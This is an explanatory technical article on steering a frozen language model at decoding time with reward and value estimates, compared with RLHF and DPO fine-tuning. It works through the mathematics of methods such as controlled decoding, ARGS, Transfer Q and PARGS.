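# Controlled decoding with several language models as an alternative to fine-tuning for alignment

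## Language models, reward models and fine-tuning

Controlled decoding changes a language model's output while the model generates text. A separate score rates possible continuations, and the system makes the better ones more likely. This leaves the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, unchanged. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further and alters its weights. Both methods serve alignment, which here means making a model's output match what people want, such as a certain tone or the refusal of dangerous requests. Recent work extends controlled decoding to combine several models, each tuned for a different purpose, in producing a single answer.

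### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its input is a prefix, which consists of the prompt and whatever part of the answer exists so far. From the prefix, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can have any size and sign, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, if the vocabulary had three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Anyone with access to the logits can change these probabilities without changing the model. Adding 1 to the third logit, for instance, raises that token's probability from 0.09 to 0.21.

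The system then samples, which means that it draws one token at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the prefix and runs the model again, until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. For a prompt x and an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on:

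P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of each token after the first depends on the tokens already drawn, so an early choice changes the probabilities of all later tokens. An answer that opens with "Sure" will soon have little in common with one that opens with "Sorry", and ordinary sampling never goes back to revise a token. Researchers often call a language model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action, which here is a token.

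### Reward models

People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A reward model turns such comparisons into a numerical score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT largely inherited. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer.

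The link between scores and preferences is usually the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of two answers to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over all pairs, which pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one.

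Only the difference between the two scores affects the probability that one answer is preferred, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that this constant may differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and an answer that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than an answer that scores 3 on another. The preferences used to train reward models are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When the team trained reward models on some contractors' preferences and tested them on others', the models predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of cases. That is close to the level of human agreement, but a mediocre answer can still often get a high score.

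A standard reward model is trained on people's comparisons of finished answers, so it scores finished answers. The most common design, according to Lambert, takes the score from the model's internal state at the final token. The model will also return a number for half an answer, but its training doesn't establish what that number means. "The drug is safe" may continue with "for most adults" or with "only in mice". *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the focus on finished answers by setting the reward to zero at every token except the one that ends the answer. Fine-tuning can use such a reward because it updates the model only after answers are complete. But a method that intervenes at each token needs some estimate of how an unfinished answer will turn out.

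### Changing the weights, and how far to change them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the InstructGPT recipe the team first fine-tuned a model on answers written by people, then fitted the reward model, then ran an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round of PPO the model generates answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the tokens of better-than-expected answers become more probable, and it restrains the size of each update. This takes up to four networks at once: the model in training, the reward model, an unchanged copy of the starting model, and a network that predicts the expected reward. The unchanged copy is the reference model, and it enters through a penalty in the quantity that training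 maximises:

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

A larger β keeps the fine-tuned model closer to the initial model. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained in this way, to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. In that solution the reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the tuned model and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry compares two answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves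 nothing except the two models' probabilities. Writing π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) )

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, compared with their probabilities under the reference model. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as or better than PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and short dialogue. DPO is also much simpler to run, and Lambert credits it with making experiments of this kind easier to do.

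The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in both methods measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and a reference Q,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

with the sum running over all tokens. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no", to which the reference model gives 0.5 each. If the new model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 in natural logarithms. Identical distributions give zero. The measure is not symmetrical (swapping P and Q here gives 0.51), and it is harshest where the new model favours something that the reference model considers very unlikely. Let the reference give 0.99 to "yes" and 0.01 to "no", and let the new model again shift 0.4 of the probability, this time towards "no". The divergence is now 1.22, more than three times as much for a shift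 of the same size.

That harshness is useful because a reward model is reliable only on the kind of text it saw in training. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a main reason for the penalty, along with preserving variety in the answers. The expected divergences at each token add up over a whole answer. Mudgal and colleagues compared models only at totals below 10 because, they say, models beyond that point show clear signs of overfitting to the reward. For a hundred-token answer, this limit allows an average of 0.1 per token, well under the 0.37 of the first example.

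Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model and changes no weights. It generates N complete answers to a prompt, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. The output stays close to the reference model. Mudgal and colleagues use an upper bound on the divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 3.6 for 100. This slow growth is also a weakness, because each additional answer changes the output less. The method can return only one of the N answers the model wrote, and the user sees nothing until all N are complete. It is still a standard baseline for fine-tuning methods, and Lambert notes that related techniques are often used in the "Pro" tiers of commercial chatbots.

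### Why combine models that already exist

RLHF and DPO build the objective into the model's weights. Mudgal and colleagues call such methods "generator improvement" and note that the resulting models are efficient to run but hard to reconfigure. Someone who later wants shorter answers, or stricter handling of medical questions, normally needs suitable preference data and a new training run. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, add that fine-tuning can overwrite a model's existing knowledge, and that outsiders often have no access to the weights of proprietary models. They acknowledge that adapters, small trainable additions to a model, have greatly reduced the resources that fine-tuning needs. But adapters still require suitable data and access to the weights.

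Developers have released many models tuned for particular purposes, and anyone can download them. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) starts from these models. It assumes that the user has a target reward and several tuned models, but does not know which rewards the developers trained them for. The task is to get answers that score well on the target reward without retraining any of the models. Large laboratories face a related problem and currently solve it with more training. Lambert describes recipes in which a developer trains separate specialists and then distils them into one final model. Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra on more than ten. This approach suits a developer who can afford the final training run and knows in advance which skills to merge.

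In papers on combining language models, an "agent" is any one of the models that help produce an answer. It need not use tools or pursue goals. In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, the two agents are a general chat model and one specialized in chemistry, and they take turns writing a single explanation, sometimes switching after only a few words.

The phrase "mixture of agents", which appears in the full title of *Collab*, covers two designs. *Collab* uses token-level switching, in which the system chooses at every token which model supplies it, so the models jointly write one answer. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) uses a response-level design, in which each model writes a complete answer and an aggregator model merges them into a new one. Token-level switching has to intervene in the sampling loop, while the response-level design needs only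 the models' text. *VeriMoA* (2025), which applies response-level Mixture-of-Agents to hardware design, describes the merging as a matter of prompting.

### From FUDGE to several models

Using predictions about the finished text to guide decoding goes back at least to *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021). Earlier methods of the same type adjusted the logits according to whether the text so far had a desired attribute, such as formality. Yang and Klein trained a small classifier to predict from a prefix whether the completed text would have the attribute. At each step, their system multiplied the language model's probability for each candidate token by the classifier's probability for the prefix with that token added, then rescaled the results to sum to one. To save time, it considered only the 200 most likely tokens.

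One test of FUDGE was to write the second line of the closing couplet for each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The line had to scan, rhyme and end a sentence. GPT-2 Medium never succeeded without steering, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and the version steered by FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. In one case the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. "Clear" would have fitted the sentence after seven syllables, but the steered model produced "pretty" first, so "clear" fell on the tenth. GPT-2 Medium was small even for its time and a program could check the task by rule, so the results are weak evidence about present-day assistants, but they do show the benefit of judging a token by how the text is likely to continue after it.

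FUDGE handled attributes that a text either has or lacks. Controlled decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues first presented in 2023, replaced these with a general reward and tied the method to the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence that underlies RLHF. It trains a network, the prefix scorer, to estimate the reward that an unfinished answer will eventually receive, and uses the estimates to steer a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed. In 2025, *Collab*, by Chakraborty and colleagues, moved from one frozen model to a pool of them, using estimates of the final reward to choose a model for each token.

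## How a reward changes the next-token probabilities

To steer a frozen model, a system needs a rule that converts estimates of the final reward into new next-token probabilities. Mudgal and colleagues derived such a rule from reinforcement learning, and *Collab* starts from a formula of the same form. The two papers use different estimates of the final reward in the formula, which can change which token the system favours.

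### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task by its states, actions and rewards. In text generation, the state, s, is the prefix and the action, z, is the next token. Each action appends its token to the prefix, so the state and action determine the next state. The reward, r, comes only with the final token. Researchers call this a token-level Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything that affects what happens next.

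The value function V(s) is the average final reward when a policy completes the prefix s. The Q-function Q(s, z) is the same average after token z is added to the prefix. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) points out that Q(s, z) equals V(s + z), where s + z is the longer prefix, because appending a token has only one possible outcome. Both functions depend on which policy writes the rest of the answer, and Mudgal and colleagues use the frozen reference model, π₀.

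Suppose researchers have tested a drug only in mice, and an answer so far reads "The drug is". The reference model gives "safe" a probability of 0.6, "probably" 0.3 and "untested" 0.1. After "safe", it continues with "for most adults" 75% of the time, for a reward of −1, and with "only in mice" 25% of the time, for a reward of 3. The value of "safe" is therefore 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0. Suppose also that "probably" has a value of 1 and "untested" a value of 2. The value of the prefix "The drug is" is the average of these three values, weighted by probability, which is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

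### Deriving the steering rule

A new policy π improves on the reference model if it favours tokens with above-average values. The advantage measures by how much:

A(s; π) = Σ π(z | s) V(s + z) − V(s)

The reference model has an advantage of zero, because V(s) is its own average. Mudgal and colleagues look for the policy that maximises

J = λ × A(s; π) − KL(π ‖ π₀)

at each prefix, where the KL divergence covers the next token only. The steering strength λ sets how much drift from the reference model a unit of expected reward may cost.

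The solution takes three steps. First, λV(s + z) is the logarithm of exp(λV(s + z)), so both parts of J fit into one sum:

J = Σ π(z | s) log( π₀(z | s) exp(λV(s + z)) / π(z | s) ) − λV(s)

Second, the products π₀(z | s) exp(λV(s + z)) do not add up to one. Dividing each by their total, Z(s), gives a proper probability distribution, q. Third, substituting q into the sum gives

J = −KL(π ‖ q) + log Z(s) − λV(s)

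Only the first term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the unique best policy is q itself:

new probability of z = π₀(z | s) × exp(λV(s + z)) / Z(s)

The rule adds λ times each token's value to its logit, then applies softmax. Adding the same constant to every value doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels in the division. The arbitrary constant that a reward model's scores carry for each prompt therefore has no effect. The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. A λ that works with one reward model may therefore be far too strong with another.

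For the three tokens in the example and λ = 1, the products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.600, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. Dividing each by their total, 2.154, gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The expected value rises from 0.5 to 1.06, and the KL divergence from the original probabilities is 0.30. Other settings of λ give the following results.

| λ | "safe" (value 0) | "probably" (value 1) | "untested" (value 2) | Expected value | KL divergence |
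|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 2.02 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increases expected value by 0.26 and divergence by 0.07, while raising it from 2 to 4 increases them by 0.36 and 0.96. At any point on this curve, a small further gain in expected value adds λ times as much divergence. As λ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the token with the highest value. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) describes the same collapse in fine-tuning, where maximising reward alone turns a language model into a degenerate distribution.

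A divergence of 0.30 is large for one token. At that rate, an answer would reach a total divergence of 10 after 34 tokens, and Mudgal and colleagues compared models only up to that total. But if all the plausible next tokens have similar values, the rule hardly changes their probabilities and the divergence is close to zero.

### The sequence-level optimum

RLHF and DPO apply the KL penalty to whole answers, and their β corresponds to 1/λ. The derivation above works again with answers in place of tokens, and the best policy is

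π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Korbak and Perez interpret this formula as Bayesian updating, in which the original model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the tuned model approximates the posterior. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* that Z(x) is intractable. It is a sum over all possible answers, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens.

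Mudgal and colleagues remark that their tokenwise problem is more restrictive than the sequence-level one. The difference comes from the value in the exponent, not from measuring drift one token at a time. The tokens' divergences add up to the whole answer's divergence if they are averaged over the prefixes that the steered model writes, as *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) specifies.

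To find the next-token probabilities of π*, one adds up the probabilities of all the answers that begin with s + z. The sum is proportional to π₀(z | s) times the average of exp(λr) over the reference model's completions of s + z. This has the same form as the steering rule if the soft value replaces V:

V_soft(s) = (1/λ) × log( average of exp(λr) over the reference model's completions of s )

The reference-model value averages the rewards. The soft value exponentiates each reward, averages the results, and takes the logarithm, which gives high rewards extra weight. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that sampling token by token with exact soft values reproduces the sequence-level optimum. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) derives the same weights from a statistical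 method that keeps several partial answers and copies the promising ones.

A system can also sample from π* without a value function by drawing complete answers from the reference model and accepting each with a probability proportional to exp(λr). Rohatgi and colleagues show that this can be slow. If π* doubles the probability of every token in a 100-token answer relative to the reference model, the whole answer becomes 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, and the number of draws grows with that ratio. With exact soft values, the work per token grows only with the change in probability at each step, which is twofold in this example.

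### Where the two values disagree

In a simple example, the reference model chooses between two prefixes, a and b, with equal probability. Prefix a always leads to a reward of 1. Prefix b leads to a reward of 0 or 2, depending on one later token, and the two outcomes are equally likely under the reference model. Both prefixes have a reference-model value of 1, so the tokenwise rule keeps them equally likely at any λ. With λ = 1, the average of exp(r) is 2.72 for a and (1 + 7.39)/2 = 4.19 for b. The sequence-level optimum therefore gives b a probability of 4.19/(2.72 + 4.19), or about 0.61.

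Prefix b should get more probability because the steering will continue. At the later token, both rules raise the probability of the reward of 2 from 0.5 to 0.88. The reference-model value leaves this out because it predicts the reward if steering stops after the current token. Over the whole answer, the tokenwise rule gets an average reward of 1.38 at a divergence of 0.16, and the sequence-level optimum gets 1.46 at 0.22. Subtracting the divergence from the reward gives 1.217 and 1.240, so the tokenwise rule is only 0.023 below the optimum here.

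The two rules also converge when steering is weak. *VaLoP* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, notes that the soft value reduces to the expected reward when the reward scale is small. At λ = 0.1, the sequence-level optimum gives b a probability of only 0.501.

With strong steering, the tokenwise rule and the sequence-level optimum can choose opposite branches. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the left branch always earns 0.1, while the right branch earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The expected rewards under the reference model are therefore 0.1 and 0.05. As λ grows, the tokenwise rule ends up always going left and earning 0.1, whereas the sequence-level optimum goes right and finds the path that earns 1. If the reference model picks each branch half the time and λ = 10, the tokenwise rule goes left 62% of the time and the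 sequence-level optimum less than 1% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that the tokenwise rule can be further from the reference model when the reference model rarely takes the left branch. Their proof includes only the divergence of the first choice. Selecting the 5% path afterwards adds another log 20, or about 3.0, so their conclusion holds for the whole answer only if the left branch is less than one-twentieth as likely as the right.

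The tokenwise rule can be expected to cause large drift for a more general reason. When the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the tokenwise rule multiplies a token's probability by exp(λp), where p is the reference model's chance of success after that token. The sequence-level optimum multiplies it by 1 − p + p × exp(λ). With λ = 10, the tokenwise rule multiplies the odds of a token with p = 0.9 against one with p = 0.1 by almost 3,000, while the sequence-level optimum multiplies them by about 9, the ratio of the two chances of success.

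Zhou and colleagues tested both rules on mathematics problems, using a one-billion-parameter network to supply the soft values. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Meta's Llama 3 8B solved 69.1% unaided, 77.8% with the tokenwise rule and 78.4% with soft values. The divergence from the reference model was 6.39 for the tokenwise rule and 2.65 for soft values. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the same model solved 25.4% unaided, 24.9% with the tokenwise rule and 27.1% with soft values. The divergence was 15.27 for the tokenwise rule and 7.14 for soft values.

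The gaps in accuracy are small, and the choice of value may not explain them. Zhou and colleagues' method also gathers training data from the steered model and learns the whole distribution of rewards instead of the average. In their tests, each of these changes added one or two percentage points. The gap in divergence is much wider, as one would expect from the odds of 3,000 against 9.

### Soft values from the end of the answer backwards

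One can also define soft values step by step. At the end of an answer the soft value is the reward. For any earlier prefix,

V_soft(s) = (1/λ) × log Σ π₀(z | s) exp(λV_soft(s + z))

Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, derive a broader version of this recursion from a different goal. They maximise the chance that at least one of k sampled answers passes a check, such as a program's unit tests, while keeping the answers varied and plausible. In their solution the probability of a token is proportional to

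(π₀(z | s) × exp(ηV(s + z)))^(1/T)

where η is the steering strength and T is the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random as it rises. Their V also takes account of how the temperature changes later choices. With T = 1 it becomes the soft value, and the formula becomes the sequence-level optimum. A system that changes the temperature therefore changes the effect of the reward as well: halving T doubles the weight on the value along with the weight on the reference model's preferences.

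The recursion also connects steering with fine-tuning. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that the logits of any language model are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. If RLHF or DPO tuned a model perfectly, the log-ratio of its probability for a token z to the reference model's would equal λ × (V_soft(s + z) − V_soft(s)). The tuned weights would then produce the same adjustments that exact soft values supply during decoding.

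### The optimal Q-function

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, object that the reference model is the wrong policy for predicting the rest of an aligned answer. They put the optimal Q-function in the exponent instead:

Q*(s, z) = the largest Q(s, z) that any policy can achieve

Because a policy may put all its probability on a single continuation, the optimal Q is the reward of the best answer that can still follow the prefix, as Rohatgi and colleagues note for the corresponding value function. In the example with two prefixes, the optimal Q is 1 for a and 2 for b. The asterisk can cause confusion because Mudgal and colleagues write V* for the reference-model value, and Zhou and colleagues use an asterisk for the soft value.

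The probability of choosing b, starting from even odds, depends on which value goes into the rule:

| Value in the exponent | Prediction for the rest of the answer | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-model value | Average reward without further steering | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Soft value | Reward under continued steering, minus the cost of its drift | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
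| Optimal Q | Highest reachable reward | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

As λ grows, the soft value approaches the optimal Q, because the best completion comes to dominate the average. At moderate λ the two can differ greatly, since the optimal Q ignores how unlikely the best completion is. Suppose that after b, the reference model earns a reward of 2 once in a million attempts and 0 otherwise. At λ = 1, using the optimal Q still gives b a probability of 0.73, while using either the soft value or the reference-model value gives it 0.27. The rule with the optimal Q penalises drift at the current token but not at later ones, so it does not solve the sequence-level problem either.

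*Transfer Q* and *Collab* write the trade-off with α, which equals 1/λ. The steered policy is then

π(z | s) = π₀(z | s) exp(Q*(s, z)/α) / C(s), with C(s) = Σ π₀(z | s) exp(Q*(s, z)/α)

Both papers print the normalising constant C(s) with exp(αQ*) instead, which is correct only when α = 1. With α = 0.5 and the drug example's values of 0, 1 and 2, the printed constant would make the probabilities add up to about 6 rather than 1. The *Collab* experiments use α = 1, so the two versions agree there.

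The optimal Q is not available in practice. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues explain that computing it requires answers from the optimal policy, which the method is trying to find. Searching for the best completion directly would mean checking an astronomical number of answers at every step. The reference-model value and the soft value also take too much computation to calculate exactly, but both are averages over text that the reference model can write, so a sample of its completions gives an estimate.

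That estimate becomes unreliable for the soft value when λ is large. In Zhou and colleagues' two-branch case with λ = 10, the 5% path supplies more than 99.9% of the right branch's average, but ten sampled completions would all miss that path 60% of the time.

*Transfer Q* replaces the unknown optimal policy with an already tuned model and uses that model's completions to estimate the final reward. *Collab* does the same with each model in its pool. Both methods therefore use the Q-functions of existing policies, which can equal the optimal Q but never exceed it.

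## Scoring unfinished answers and choosing how often to intervene

The steering rule needs a value for every token it might choose, but exact values take too much computation, so the builder of a steered system has to estimate them. An existing reward model can score the unfinished answer as it stands, a new network can be trained to predict the final reward, or a language model can write possible endings for the reward model to score. The builder must also decide whether to intervene at every token, after each block of tokens, or only once an answer is complete.

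### Applying a full-answer reward model to prefixes

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use the cheapest source, a standard reward model for finished answers. At each step the frozen model proposes its k most likely next tokens. The system appends each one to the prefix and passes the result to the reward model as if the answer ended there. The score of token z is

score(z) = logit(z) + w × r(s + z)

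where the weight w plays the part of λ and the reward model's score stands in for the value. The greedy version of ARGS takes the token with the highest score, and the stochastic version samples from the softmax of the scores.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with ten candidates per step, using a public set of conversations about helpful and harmless answers. The greedy version raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. That percentage means little, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and the same reward model both steered the decoding and scored the answers. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated the ARGS answer at least as good in 64.33% of 300 comparisons with greedy decoding, and in 54.33% of comparisons with ordinary sampling from the 40 most likely tokens. Both figures count ties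 as successes, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%, and the second result is hardly evidence of an improvement.

The average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term rewards. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more basic reason why the method may fail. The Bradley-Terry loss contains only the scores of finished answers, so two reward models that give finished answers the same scores have the same loss, however they score prefixes. A reward model could fit the preference data perfectly while scoring every prefix as zero, and ARGS would then leave the frozen model's choices unchanged until the last token. Another could fit the data just as well but rank the prefixes in the wrong order.

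This argument proves only that prefix scores can be arbitrary. A real reward model uses the same weights for prefixes and finished answers, so it probably scores a prefix roughly as if the text stopped there. Sometimes that is a good guess at the finished answer's score, since an insult in the first sentence lowers both. But the prefix "The drug is safe" looks like a false claim even if the next words would have been "only in mice".

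Rashid and colleagues also compared a reward model with human judgement. They took 40 pairs of summaries, left ten pairs whole, and cut ten pairs each to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them 80% of the time on whole summaries, but 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the three shorter lengths, which is no better than chance. With so few pairs at each length, and fewer still after excluding ties, the test can't show whether longer prefixes are easier to score than shorter ones.

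ARGS also needs k reward-model calls for every token. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) describes a way to reduce this computation. If the reward model's internal state at each token does not depend on later tokens, the system can store those states and process only the new token for each candidate. For a 128-token answer with ten candidates per step, this means processing 1,280 answer tokens instead of about 82,600.

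A small reward model also reduces the overhead. Rashid and colleagues estimate that scoring ten candidates adds 47% to the computation of Llama 2 7B when the reward model is about 20 times smaller. They count only one token of work per candidate, but their reward model, DeBERTa, reads text in both directions and must reprocess the whole text each time, so the true overhead is larger.

### Training a prefix scorer

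A prefix scorer learns the value function directly, and Mudgal and colleagues give two ways to train one. The first, CD-FUDGE, adapts Yang and Klein's method to a general reward. The frozen model writes an answer to each training prompt and the reward model scores it. The scorer, V_θ, then has to predict that final reward from every prefix of the answer. If s_t is the prefix after t tokens, the loss for one answer is

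½ Σ (V_θ(s_t) − r(x, y))²

with the sum running over all positions t. A single answer is a noisy guide to the value of its prefixes. Over many answers, however, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average reward, which is the value function. For "safe" in the drug example, that average is 0.

The second method, CD-Q, uses the fact that the value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities. Reinforcement learning calls this a Bellman identity. The loss has the same form with a different target:

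½ Σ (V_θ(s_t) − v_t)²

v_t = Σ π₀(z | s_t) V_θ(s_t + z) before the end of the answer, and v_t = r(x, y) at the end

Except at the final token, the scorer's training targets are calculated from its own predictions. Each update holds the target v_t fixed and changes only the current prediction. For "The drug is", the target is 0.5, the weighted average of the three candidate next tokens' values, which can be calculated without completing the answer.

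The choice between CD-FUDGE and CD-Q depends largely on the available data. CD-FUDGE needs answers from the frozen model, because the average reward has to reflect how that model continues. Mudgal and colleagues note that CD-Q can learn from answers from any source if the frozen model's probabilities are available during training. But under CD-Q, an error in the score of a longer prefix can affect the targets for shorter ones. If the scorer rates "safe" too high by 1, the target for "The drug is" rises by 0.6, because the frozen model gives "safe" a probability of 0.6. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* also trains on every prefix with a squared loss, but it uses existing texts with known scores. Its scorer therefore learns how those texts tended to continue, which may differ from what the frozen model would write.

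A scorer learns the values for one frozen model. Rashid and colleagues object that a new model requires new rollouts and a new scorer, although Mudgal and colleagues report some success in transferring a scorer to another model without retraining. Mudgal and colleagues' scorer outputs one number per vocabulary token, so it needs only one call at each step, while a scorer with a single output needs one call per candidate.

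### Completing the answer with a tuned model

A system can avoid both problems, misleading prefix scores and the training of a scorer, by finishing the answer before scoring it. *Transfer Q* does this with a language model that someone has already tuned. In what Chakraborty and colleagues call direct transfer, the developer tuned that model on the target reward. At each step the tuned model proposes k tokens and completes the answer after each one. The reward model scores the finished answers, and the average score for token z becomes the estimate of its value. The system then samples from

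π_tuned(z | s) × exp(λ × estimated value of z) / Z(s)

This formula starts with the tuned model's probabilities, whereas controlled decoding starts with those of the untuned reference model. Both fine-tuning and steering therefore move the output away from the reference model.

Indirect transfer uses a model tuned on a reward r_b that differs from the target reward r. If fine-tuning reached the sequence-level optimum, the model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r_b/β), where β is the penalty on drift. Multiplying this by exp((r − r_b)/β) replaces r_b with r, so a system can keep the model's completions and weight each one by that factor in the average.

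The correction requires the user to know r_b, and it becomes unstable when the two rewards disagree. With β = 0.5, a completion that scores 2 points higher on the target reward than on r_b gets 55 times the weight of one that scores the same on both, so a few completions can dominate the estimate.

Chakraborty and colleagues report up to 1.45 times the average reward of controlled decoding, and a GPT-4 win-tie rate of up to 67.34% against it. The reward ratio depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point, and the win-tie rate again counts ties as well as wins. Part of the improvement may also come from the tuned model rather than the better value estimates, since that model was already closer to the target before steering.

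Scoring unfinished answers by completing them takes a lot of computation. If a system tries ten candidates at each token of a 128-token answer and completes each candidate once, it generates about 81,000 tokens of completions. A single completion also gives a noisy estimate, and halving the noise takes four times as many completions.

### Reward models built to score tokens

Another group of methods trains the reward model itself to give useful scores before the answer is complete. PARGS, the method that Rashid and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but applies it to prefixes. It cuts both answers of a preference pair after i tokens and minimises

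−log σ(r(x, first i tokens of preferred answer) − r(x, first i tokens of rejected answer))

for many values of i. Each prefix inherits the label of the answer it came from. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores reflects how often the first prefix belongs to the preferred answer and the second to the rejected one.

When GPT-2 Large summarised Reddit posts, PARGS averaged 2.36 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, −0.11 for unsteered sampling, 2.2 for best-of-10 and 2.41 for PPO. In a dialogue test with Llama 2 7B, the difference between PARGS and ARGS was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). In a later test by much the same team, with Llama 3.2 1B as the summariser, PARGS scored 1.56 and ARGS 1.46, a gap smaller than the standard error of either score. Training on prefixes clearly helped in the first test, but the size of the benefit seems to depend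 heavily on the models.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that later test in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, where they also identify a flaw in PARGS. Suppose the best answer to a prompt and two poor answers begin with prefix p, while a decent answer begins with prefix q. The data contain three comparisons, in which the best answer beats the decent one and the decent one beats each of the poor ones. Prefix p wins one of its three comparisons against q, so training sets its score below q's by log 2, or about 0.69, even though only p can lead to the best answer. The score of a prefix thus depends on which answers happen to be in the data.

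Rashid and colleagues object to controlled decoding on similar grounds. Suppose the frozen model continues p to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and always continues q to a reward of 4. The reference-model values are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding ranks q higher. Rashid and colleagues regard this as an error, but the better choice depends on how strongly the system steers afterwards. If steering stopped, q would be better. The soft value, which allows for continued steering, is 4 for q at any steering strength λ. For p it is 5.31 at λ = 1 and 1.70 at λ = 0.1, so p is better only when steering is strong enough.

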